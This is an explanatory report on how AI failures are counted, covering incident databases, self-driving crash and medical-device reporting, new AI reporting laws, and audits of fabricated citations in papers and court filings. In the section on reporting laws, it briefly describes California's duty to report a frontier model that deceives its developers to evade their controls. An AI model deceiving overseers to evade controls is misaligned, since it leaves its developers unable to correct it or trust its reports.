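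They then estimated the true numbers from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. The estimated share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33% while the number of database entries rose six- to tenfold. These estimates are rough, since they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Allowing for the uncertainty, the researchers gave a probability of only 58.6% to their conclusion that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

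Public attention also matters, but its effect is hard to measure. In the deepfake data, months with many Google searches for "deepfake" tended to have more incidents, but Abraham and colleagues could not rule out chance. They also describe how news and databases can influence each other. In early 2026 an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Sean McGregor, who founded AIID, lists the coverage among the database's achievements in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). His paper with Abraham treats it as a warning, because the public took an informal post for research.

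A rise in recorded incidents can reflect one contributor having more time to report them. Agarwal and Nene found that a single contributor, Daniel Atherton, had submitted 149 of AIID's 657 incidents by May 2024. If he had had less time, the database would have listed fewer incidents, even if just as many AI failures had occurred.

### Six filters

An event must pass six filters to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. For each filter, the table gives an example of what tends to pass and what tends not to.

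| Filter | What has to happen | More likely to pass | More likely to be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can see the harm | A car crash | A treatment that a patient never received |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | A chatbot's shocking reply | A refusal letter that does not mention AI |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | An accident in a regulated industry | Wrong advice over the telephone |
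| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Evidence in a public trial | A company's confidential review |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A story in a large English-language newspaper | A story in a small paper in another language |
| Scope | The event fits the definition | One injury on a known date | A slight bias across thousands of decisions |

These losses multiply, so the databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic and novel events involving articulate English-speaking victims. The researchers' example of a case among the least likely to appear is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and eventually the lender replaces the model.

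Public incident databases are likely to miss an ordinary bad decision based on a wrong AI answer, because it can go unnoticed or unreported at almost every stage. Suppose a housing officer asks a chatbot how long applicants must have lived in the area. It answers five years when the rule is three, and the officer turns someone down. The applicant doesn't know the rule, the letter doesn't mention the chatbot, and the officer's question isn't in the file. If a manager discovers the mistake, the council will probably correct it quietly, and a journalist who heard about it might not think it was news.

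Suppose, as an invented example, that AI errors lead to 100,000 wrong decisions. People notice a fifth of these and trace a quarter of those to AI. Half of the traced cases leave a record, and a tenth of the records reach someone who publishes them. The database picks up a fifth of the published cases, and nine in ten of those fit its definition of an incident. It would then list 45 of the original 100,000 decisions.

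Disclosure is especially difficult for companies, which often know the most about their own failures. McGregor explains that a written account of how a product harmed someone could be used against its maker in court. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports without calling anything a harm.

The scope filter removes some of the information most useful for measuring how often errors lead to decisions. Atherton and McGregor's rules normally exclude a wrong answer that nobody relied on, or a false citation that a lawyer removes from a private draft. The 400 errors that the staff caught in the invented organisation would therefore be missing. AIID accepts some near harms, for example when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. But it usually excludes cases where a built-in safeguard worked as intended, so its near misses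 provide little evidence of how well safeguards work.

A database may also exclude decisions that cause no lasting damage. AIID may include an unjustified account suspension or a court filing that someone later corrected, but AIM counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm. A loan refusal that a bank reversed the next morning might therefore appear in AIID but not as an incident in AIM.

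False citations that reach a court are a partial exception to this, because the opposing party has a reason to check them and judges describe them in public rulings. A separate database collects these rulings.

### A test against California's records

California offers a rare opportunity to compare a news-based count with an official one. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must also report how many miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues took AIID's 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 and compared the monthly numbers with the DMV's from January 2019 onwards. AIID recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the DMV recorded 0 to 22 collisions.

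AIID's monthly counts did not show when collisions were rising or falling, although they would have if the database had missed the same share every month. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would mean they moved in perfect step and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. Either series therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared). Because news reports may arrive late, the researchers also shifted the series by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with a shift of two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

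They then sorted every month in each series into one of six phases, based on the number of incidents and the recent trend. The phases, an idea borrowed from epidemic monitoring, range from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. Suppose two doctors each label 90% of X-rays normal at random, without looking at them. Both will say "normal" for 81% of the X-rays and "abnormal" for 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time without knowing anything. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

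κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa here is 0.062, so knowing the phase in AIID is almost no help in guessing the phase in the official record.

The test is somewhat harsh on the database because AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, which put those months in a phase that never occurs in the DMV series. The two series therefore could not agree in 54% of months, and kappa could not have exceeded about 0.40. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.15, which is still poor.

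The two sources also cover different cars. AIID's incidents come from several places and include Teslas with a human driver in charge, while the DMV's collisions all come from companies testing in California. Journalists' choices therefore don't explain all of the mismatch. The paper gives the length of the period as 85 months, but its dates span only 74. Correcting this could change the exact figures, but it is unlikely to make such a weak correlation strong.

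The clearest sign that news coverage skews the AI Incident Database (AIID) comes from Cruise, a company that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road, and the company suspended operations. The DMV had recorded six to eight Cruise collisions a month before the suspension, and recorded almost none after it. In AIID, the number of self-driving incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to the burst of news coverage, although it was small enough to be chance.

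The researchers can also use the official mileage to calculate a rate, which AIID alone cannot provide. Between December 2020 and November 2024 there were 39 incidents in AIID and 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to decline, and the researchers conclude that the spread of self-driving cars explains the number of incidents, rather than greater danger. The evidence for this is weak because the decline was not statistically significant and some of the incidents happened outside California.

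### Can experts recover what the statistics miss?

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can still learn from its incidents. They read the AIID reports themselves, excluding Teslas and incidents outside California, and assumed that the number of miles driven mattered more than changes in how safe each car was. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. In a conference abstract, they say that experts reading reports this way find turning points that the statistics miss.

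The DMV data, which are the official record, provide a check on this. A statistical method for detecting sudden changes found five in the DMV data: April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The same method applied to AIID found two of the five, February 2021 and November 2024. The experts' first date is too early to compare. Their second is six months after the December 2021 change and their third is two months after the August 2023 change, so they came near two changes that the method missed in AIID.

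But 56 of the 74 months between January 2019 and February 2025 are within six months of at least one of the five official changes, so two months picked at random would both be that close about 57% of the time. The experts also missed the other three changes. They wrote the comparison themselves, so they knew the official data, and the paper describes no independent panel.

Reading the AIID reports did show that Cruise's arrival and departure changed how many driverless cars were on the road, which a monthly count cannot show. The researchers accept that this describes deployment, not the risk from each car. A fairer test would ask outside experts who had not seen the official figures to read the reports and write down their own dates before anyone compared them with those figures. It would also need to cover industries less famous than self-driving cars, since anyone who followed the news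 in 2023 already knew about Cruise.

### What the databases are good for

One well-documented case can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened, even if nobody knows how common it is. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Armed police handcuffed the student. Nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, and a school with a similar system can require confirmation without waiting for a national error rate.

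With many cases, researchers can also look for common causes. Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 incidents involving children and found that harm was more often associated with misuse, poor oversight or how systems were deployed than with defects in the model. They call the findings about causes provisional because the people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately. Of the incidents, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID, so a count of such incidents depends heavily on where researchers look.

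A more ambitious use of these databases is early warning. After adjusting the number of deepfake incidents for search interest and the popularity of deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues found a lasting increase that began in March 2022, about a year before the raw numbers surged. But they found it years afterwards, with data that nobody had in 2022. They also measured how many people used the software by counting the "stars" that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had given to eight deepfake programs, and star counts are only loosely related to the number of fakes.

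Paeth, Abraham, Mengesha and their respective colleagues warn against treating these counts as rates, for much the same reasons as Santoro. The OECD's own analysis of AIM, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, compares each theme's share of media coverage. Mengesha and colleagues also treat the databases' counts as a minimum, since at least the listed harms have occurred. But duplicates and unproven allegations can make even that minimum too high.

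*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) shows how to use the data without a rate. The researchers asked whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems went on to cause. They combined the three databases, removed duplicates and AIM entries without actual harm from AI, and were left with 9,001 incidents. They compared these with the risks that companies listed on American stock exchanges had disclosed in their official filings. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the event.

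For 950 of the 1,901 matched incidents (50%), the filings did not mention that kind of risk before or after the incident. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false information and malfunctions, but 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers could count the matched incidents, so they could calculate these shares without knowing how many other incidents had gone unreported in the news.

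They acknowledge that news coverage favours large companies in English-speaking countries and that private companies don't make these filings. The lack of filings excludes OpenAI, even though it was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. A filing matched an incident if it mentioned the same broad type of risk, so a vague warning could count as disclosure. The 50% therefore applies only to publicly known incidents at listed companies, not to all AI harms.

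In the same data, the companies involved had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings, so the databases would contain few of these incidents if they depended on the companies to report them.

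## What does compulsory reporting add?

Companies rarely publicise their own failures, but a law can require them to report these to a regulator. The number of recorded failures then depends less on what interests journalists or what employees remember. The table compares six such reporting requirements. The first two have existed for years, and the others come from newer laws on AI, some of which have not yet taken effect.

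| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US automated vehicles | A crash soon after automation was in use, above a threshold of damage or injury | Named manufacturers and operators | 5 days, or the middle of the next month for lesser crashes | $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million | Individual reports, partly redacted |
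| US medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | For manufacturers, 30 days, or 5 if the danger is urgent | Fines, seizure of the product or a court order | Individual reports |
| EU, high-risk AI systems (from December 2027) | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Companies that supply the systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure | Set by each country | No publication required |
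| EU, the most powerful general-purpose models | Much the same | Developers | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No publication required |
| California, frontier models | Catastrophic harm, and certain losses of control, thefts and deceptions | Developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
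| New York, frontier models (from January 2027) | Close to California's | Large developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | A yearly report |

None of the six obliges anyone to report how often people used the AI, so a rate always requires a denominator from somewhere else.

### Crashes per million miles

The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required crash reports from makers and operators of automated vehicles since 2021. The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. A company must report even if it learned of the crash from a newspaper or a lawsuit and has not verified the account.

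This means the company doesn't have to judge whether its software made a mistake, but also that many reports contain no AI error. If a human driver runs into the back of a driverless taxi waiting at a red light and causes enough damage, the crash must be reported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied the reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body. Of 159 crashes serious enough to compare with crashes of human-driven vehicles, they judged that the automated vehicle was or may have been the main contributor in 23.

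Compulsory reporting gives far better coverage than the news-based databases. Teoh and colleagues found 977 distinct incidents in three and a half years of federal reports, whereas Abraham and colleagues had only 75 self-driving incidents from more than ten years of the AI Incident Database.

Only Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate. For every million miles driven from 2021 to 2024, its driverless cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind people report to the police. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The gap ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was slightly higher but was based on only two such crashes.

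The 68% depends on what counts as a crash. The human figure comes from police records, and according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), drivers fail to report around half of all crashes. Until 2025, Waymo had to report even trivial contact. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the famous name on its side. Their counts show how much the answer matters:

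| Waymo's driverless crashes | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers' 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police report likely or possible | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police report likely | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row is an unfair comparison because it includes Waymo's scrapes but only the human crashes that were reported to the police. A newspaper could still make this comparison in good faith by dividing the federal count by the mileage.

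Teoh and colleagues seem to have undercounted the automated cars' reportable crashes. They counted 159, but by their own percentages the police were involved in about 180, made up of 16% of the crashes they rated not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 68% of the rest. They think their method, if anything, overcounted, because many crashes they rated as reportable had no recorded police involvement. If Waymo's driverless total were too low by the same proportion as the overall count, its rate would still be about 64% below the human rate.

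Choosing the human baseline is just as difficult. Abraham and colleagues cite a national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, half the figure that Teoh and colleagues use. The national rate includes motorways, which are safer per mile, and it counts a two-car collision once, whereas Teoh and colleagues count each car involved. The type of street also affects the comparison. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and nobody has published the mileage needed to correct for this.

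Injury rates are also harder to interpret because 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated the effect of empty cars for several companies. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human driver. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone inside, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Avoiding injuries because a car is empty is a real benefit, but it is weak evidence of how well the software drives.

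Waymo's own, more recent figures cover about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with an inflated airbag than its human benchmark, a difference of 357 crashes. That implies roughly 80 crashes where human drivers would have had about 435, or 0.3 per million miles against 1.6. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone calls the police, so counting these crashes avoids the hardest part of the comparison, though Waymo chose the benchmark. The insurers' association NAMIC is also asking for claims data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

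### The same form, filled in differently

Even in this unusually well-documented field, companies fill in the forms differently. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise always entered a remote operator. A search for crashes from 2021 to 2024 with "none" as the operator returns 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

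Counting tows can also overstate how serious driverless crashes are. Regulators treat a tow as a sign of serious damage, but fleets also send trucks for cars that cannot restart their automation after a light knock. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party did. Counting every tow made serious reversing crashes appear to be ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang ignored tows of the automated vehicles, no serious reversing crashes remained.

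The written descriptions also leave things out. Jang had an AI model judge from the descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would report to the police. It rejected 18% of the crashes with an inflated airbag because the text never mentioned the airbag, although the company had ticked the box for it elsewhere on the form. The wording can also mislead. In 26 crashes, the points of contact implied that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model recognised only seven from the companies' descriptions.

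The 2025 amendment introduced a $1,000 damage threshold for minor crashes. Companies must still report crashes below the threshold if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved, which sensibly keeps many of the cases in which the software is most likely to have erred. However, any graph that spans June 2025 may show a fall in reported crashes caused by the new rule.

Using a driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while a human supervises, is closer to relying on a chatbot, but the crash reports for these systems are much weaker. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that most of the cars are privately owned and that a manufacturer may never hear about a crash. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically can report more crashes than a competitor simply because it knows about more.

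### When a wrong answer isn't a malfunction

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps MAUDE, a public database of problems with medical devices. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report dangerous malfunctions, which hospitals may report voluntarily.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices for 2010 to 2023. The reports comprised 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. In both deaths, the family member who reported it did not indicate that the device was responsible. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). The paper also states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports,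 but this contradicts its own breakdown, in which the four most reported product types make up only 82%.

A high number of reports doesn't necessarily mean a product is bad. Some people who complained about the glucose monitor had used it wrongly, in one case with expired test strips, and its manufacturer may just be conscientious about reporting. Researchers can't easily investigate further, because none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event and 73% did not record whether a health professional had reported it.

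Recalls offer a rough test of how much MAUDE misses. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Only 52 had any report in the database. Of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled, 14 had a report there. Adding safety notices from 18 European countries raised the number with any recorded problem to 21, leaving 22 with none in either source. Manufacturers may have recalled some of these devices before anyone encountered the fault, and the researchers searched by product name, which can miss reports. Still, a lack of reports seems to be weak evidence that a device works well.

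Even counting both sources, only 26 of the 903 devices had a recorded problem with their output. Most wrong outputs that clinicians follow are probably never recorded, and Babic and colleagues give part of the reason. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Nobody can call that a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is clearly wrong, but no doctor treating one of them can see this, and the report form covers one event at a time.

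The doctor must also notice the mistake. A patient whom the software wrongly rates as low-risk goes home without a test, and if the disease appears a year later, it may look like bad luck. Researchers reviewing old records might find the case, but nobody will report it unless they suspect the device. If a doctor overrules bad advice, no injury follows and there is usually nothing to report. Doctors who find a tool useless may just stop looking at it.

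One case that did reach the database shows how much has to happen before an error is reported. In January 2019, a patient received a reassuring result from HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans. The patient later developed serious chest pain, another scan contradicted the first result, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. HeartFlow reported an injury but later attributed the false result to one of its human analysts, not to its AI.

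Many of the AI systems people now consult are outside this regime. A doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a dose is not using an FDA-authorised device, so a wrong answer does not clearly belong in MAUDE.

### Laws that wait for a catastrophe

The EU's AI Act has the broadest definition of the six. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The rules for "high-risk" systems cover software that companies sell for hiring, credit scoring or decisions about public benefits, so an unlawfully discriminatory rejection could qualify as a serious incident without any physical injury. An ordinary mistake, such as misreading an applicant's income, probably would not.

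Suppliers of these systems do not have to file such reports yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. For medical devices, the Act will add only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of injuries.

The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. But a developer usually sees a conversation at most, while the decision someone based on it is recorded in another organisation's files.

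California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, which developers train with exceptionally large amounts of computing. Developers must report deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade their controls if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds and a shorter reporting deadline.

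California's emergency services office has to produce yearly anonymised summaries from January 2027, so there is no annual series under either state law yet. Even once the summaries are published, readers will be able to infer almost nothing about everyday decisions from a low number. The false fixture in the Maccabi Tel Aviv case involved no crash, medical device or catastrophe, and it would count in Europe only if someone showed that the AI error had led to a breach of fundamental-rights law. Air Canada's misleading advice about fares would fall below every threshold in the table. A housing officer's mistake about a residence rule would too, unless the refusal breached fundamental-rights law.

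### What a duty cannot reach

Compulsory reporting works best when the event is physical and the company has data from the machine. Even then, the company describes its own failure. Cruise's first federal reports on its accident of October 2023 left out that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A crash leaves an injured person, a damaged car and often video, so investigators can discover what a report omits. If an insurer classifies a wrongly refused claim as a "processing error", there may be no evidence to contradict it.

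Fear of liability affects how much companies write as well as whether they report. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted nearly all the crash descriptions, some of them completely. Lawmakers have tried to reduce this fear. Under FDA rules, a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, and California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. California's exemption may produce more candid reports, but it prevents outsiders from checking them for the kinds of faults that Jang found in the public vehicle data.

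No penalty can make people report an error they have not recognised. In the invented example of 100,000 wrong decisions, people recognised only 5,000 as AI errors. Suppose a law required every organisation to report the known cases that caused death or serious injury, and that one in a hundred known cases did. With perfect compliance, the regulator would receive 50 reports, hardly more than the 45 that reached the news-based database. If the law covered every known case, the regulator would receive 5,000 reports but still miss the other 95,000 wrong decisions.

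## How many AI errors survive in finished documents?

Researchers can look for errors themselves, rather than wait for reports, by auditing a defined set of documents against an independent standard. They can then find mistakes that nobody had recognised, and they know how many documents they checked. The standard is the hard part, because judging whether a medical paper's argument is sound can take an expert hours, and another expert may disagree.

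References are much easier to judge, because a cited study or ruling either exists or it doesn't. Language models sometimes invent studies in scientific papers and earlier rulings in lawyers' briefs. An invented reference in a published paper has got past the authors, the editor and usually two or more expert reviewers. Such references can therefore help identify documents in which someone probably used AI output without checking it.

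### Two and a half million medical papers

The largest audit appeared in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, in May 2026. Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for health care at Columbia University, began it after a journal queried a reference in a paper he had submitted. The AI tool he had used to polish the paper had inserted a source that didn't exist (Bove, 2026, *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*).

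Topaz and his colleagues checked the references in 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical research. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how their software looked up references by identification number, where they had one, and compared the publication's details with those in the reference. It then filtered out harmless mismatches and searched four databases for the remaining cited titles. The researchers counted a title found under another number as a reference error and a title found in none of the databases as a fabrication.

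Among the 97.1 million references that could be checked, 4,046 were found to be fabricated, or about one in 24,000. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The study also reports that fabrications rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. One in 277 is only 36 per 10,000, so these higher figures seem to count fabricated references rather than the papers containing them, since one paper can contain several.

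The software's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated, or 360, were probably false alarms. If these were spread evenly over the period, they would amount to about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. Removing them would hardly change the figure for late 2025 but would cut the figure for 2023 by more than a third, so the true increase would be closer to twentyfold than to the reported twelvefold. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026) that the researchers had validated their method on 500 records but published too few details about it.

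Missed fabrications are probably a bigger problem than false alarms. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the researchers did not estimate their software's sensitivity. They also left out 28.5 million references without a PubMed number. A study that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, but a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that most of the fakes in the audit had acquired one by accident, when a publisher's or the archive's software matched them to a similar real paper. If that is right, the audit excluded the references most likely to be fake, and the estimate of one in 277 could be far too low.

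The researchers could not establish who or what invented each reference, and some of the patterns pointed to paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. The 2023 rate gives a rough baseline for fabrication before the new chatbots had much effect, because papers take 100 to 200 days to get published and few written with those chatbots would have appeared before mid-2024, when the sharpest rise began. About 3.5 in every 10,000 papers had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with 36 in early 2026. The baseline therefore accounts for roughly one in ten of the affected papers in early 2026. More paper mills or changes in what the archive includes could explain part of the other nine in ten.

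All these rates include papers whose authors never used AI. Bove cites a medical journal that found some AI-generated text in 36% of its papers. If the same share of the archive's papers contained AI-generated text, and all the fabrications came from those papers, the rate in early 2026 would be about one in 100 AI-assisted papers, rather than one in 277 of all papers.

### A random sample and a conference

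*Nature*'s journalists got a higher figure from a much smaller audit. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software to publishers. The company randomly sampled more than 4,000 articles, book chapters and conference papers from 2025, with equal numbers for each month from each of five large publishers. Its software gave each publication a risk score based on how many serious problems its references had and how much these resembled AI mistakes. The company had generated 20,000 artificial papers with two AI models to learn what AI mistakes look like.

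The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one source that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine, and the other 13 remained unclear, often because the cited journal was regional and in another language. Counting all 100 publications the software ranked highest, without the manual check, would have overstated the problem by about half.

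If 65 in 4,000 publications (1.6%) is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 contain an invalid reference. With sampling error, the range is about 90,000 to 145,000. The true number is probably higher, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand, and the sample left out small publishers, which have less money for checking.

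The third audit covers NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on AI research. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers for *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They work for GPTZero, which sells the software they used and advertises it in the same article. The software flags every reference it cannot find online, and a person then decides whether the mistake looks AI-generated. They published 100 confirmed examples from 51 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. Four of these examples list placeholder names as authors, such as "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname".

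GPTZero's definition is broader than Topaz's. GPTZero counted references that gave real papers invented authors, and one that left out two real authors and added a wrong one. Topaz and his colleagues would not have called these fabricated, because the cited titles exist. GPTZero says it found hundreds of such references in all, so the 1.1% covers only the papers on its published list.

| Audit | Documents | With at least one false reference | What counted |
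|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, 2025 | Open-access biomedical papers | 0.22% | No database had the title |
| Topaz and colleagues, early 2026 | The same | 0.36% | The same |
| Naddaf and Quill, 2025 | All subjects, five large publishers | 1.6% | Journalists could not find the publication |
| Shmatko and colleagues, 2025 | Accepted papers at one AI conference | 1.1% | Invented or altered details typical of AI |

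For 2025, *Nature*'s figure is about seven times Topaz's. Some of the gap may come from the range of subjects, but *Nature* also checked references without a PubMed number. None of the three teams measured how many fake references its method missed in real papers, which they could do by planting some. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) built such a test for legal documents by inserting false citations into 1,300 excerpts from briefs.

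Published papers also exclude the fake references that editors stopped. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told Naddaf and Quill that the software flags about ten times as many suspicious references in submitted manuscripts as in published work. That suggests that publishers catch most of them, although editors reject many manuscripts for other reasons and the publishers who try such software may have the worst problem. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, said she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. She had started looking for them only in 2025, so the number that get published depends on how hard editors look as well as on how often authors err.

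### Invented rulings in court

Judges can catch AI errors more easily than editors can, because the opposing side does much of the checking. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected similar cases from around the world since April 2025. He had 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

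Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system invented. An accusation from the other side is usually not enough. A false citation therefore enters the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the ruling. He often doesn't learn of it, because most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the main commercial database of rulings, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025).

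The counts depend heavily on who collects them and how. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that journalists who searched published judgments in England and Wales found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. One of these involved a police officer who had asked Copilot to write a tear-jerking victim statement, which is a different problem from a false citation. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 cases for the whole United Kingdom by October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

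Charlotin's quarterly counts seem to have started falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible, but the recent counts will probably rise because he keeps adding older cases. The database had 1,455 entries on 17 May and grew by 879 in the next six months, while the quarterly figures account for only about 700 rulings in that time. The other 180 or so must be earlier rulings that he found late. Judges may also have stopped mentioning AI errors because they are no longer surprised by them.

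Dividing these cases by all court cases gives a tiny rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 American cases with the 40 million that one legal database lists since January 2023, and gets roughly one in 41,000. Clio warns that the numerator contains only fabrications that someone caught and that the denominator includes cases in which nobody used AI. The rate is also unstable. Vaquill, another legal software company, counted 1,492 American cases in Charlotin's database in October 2026, which would make the rate one in 27,000 with the same denominator.

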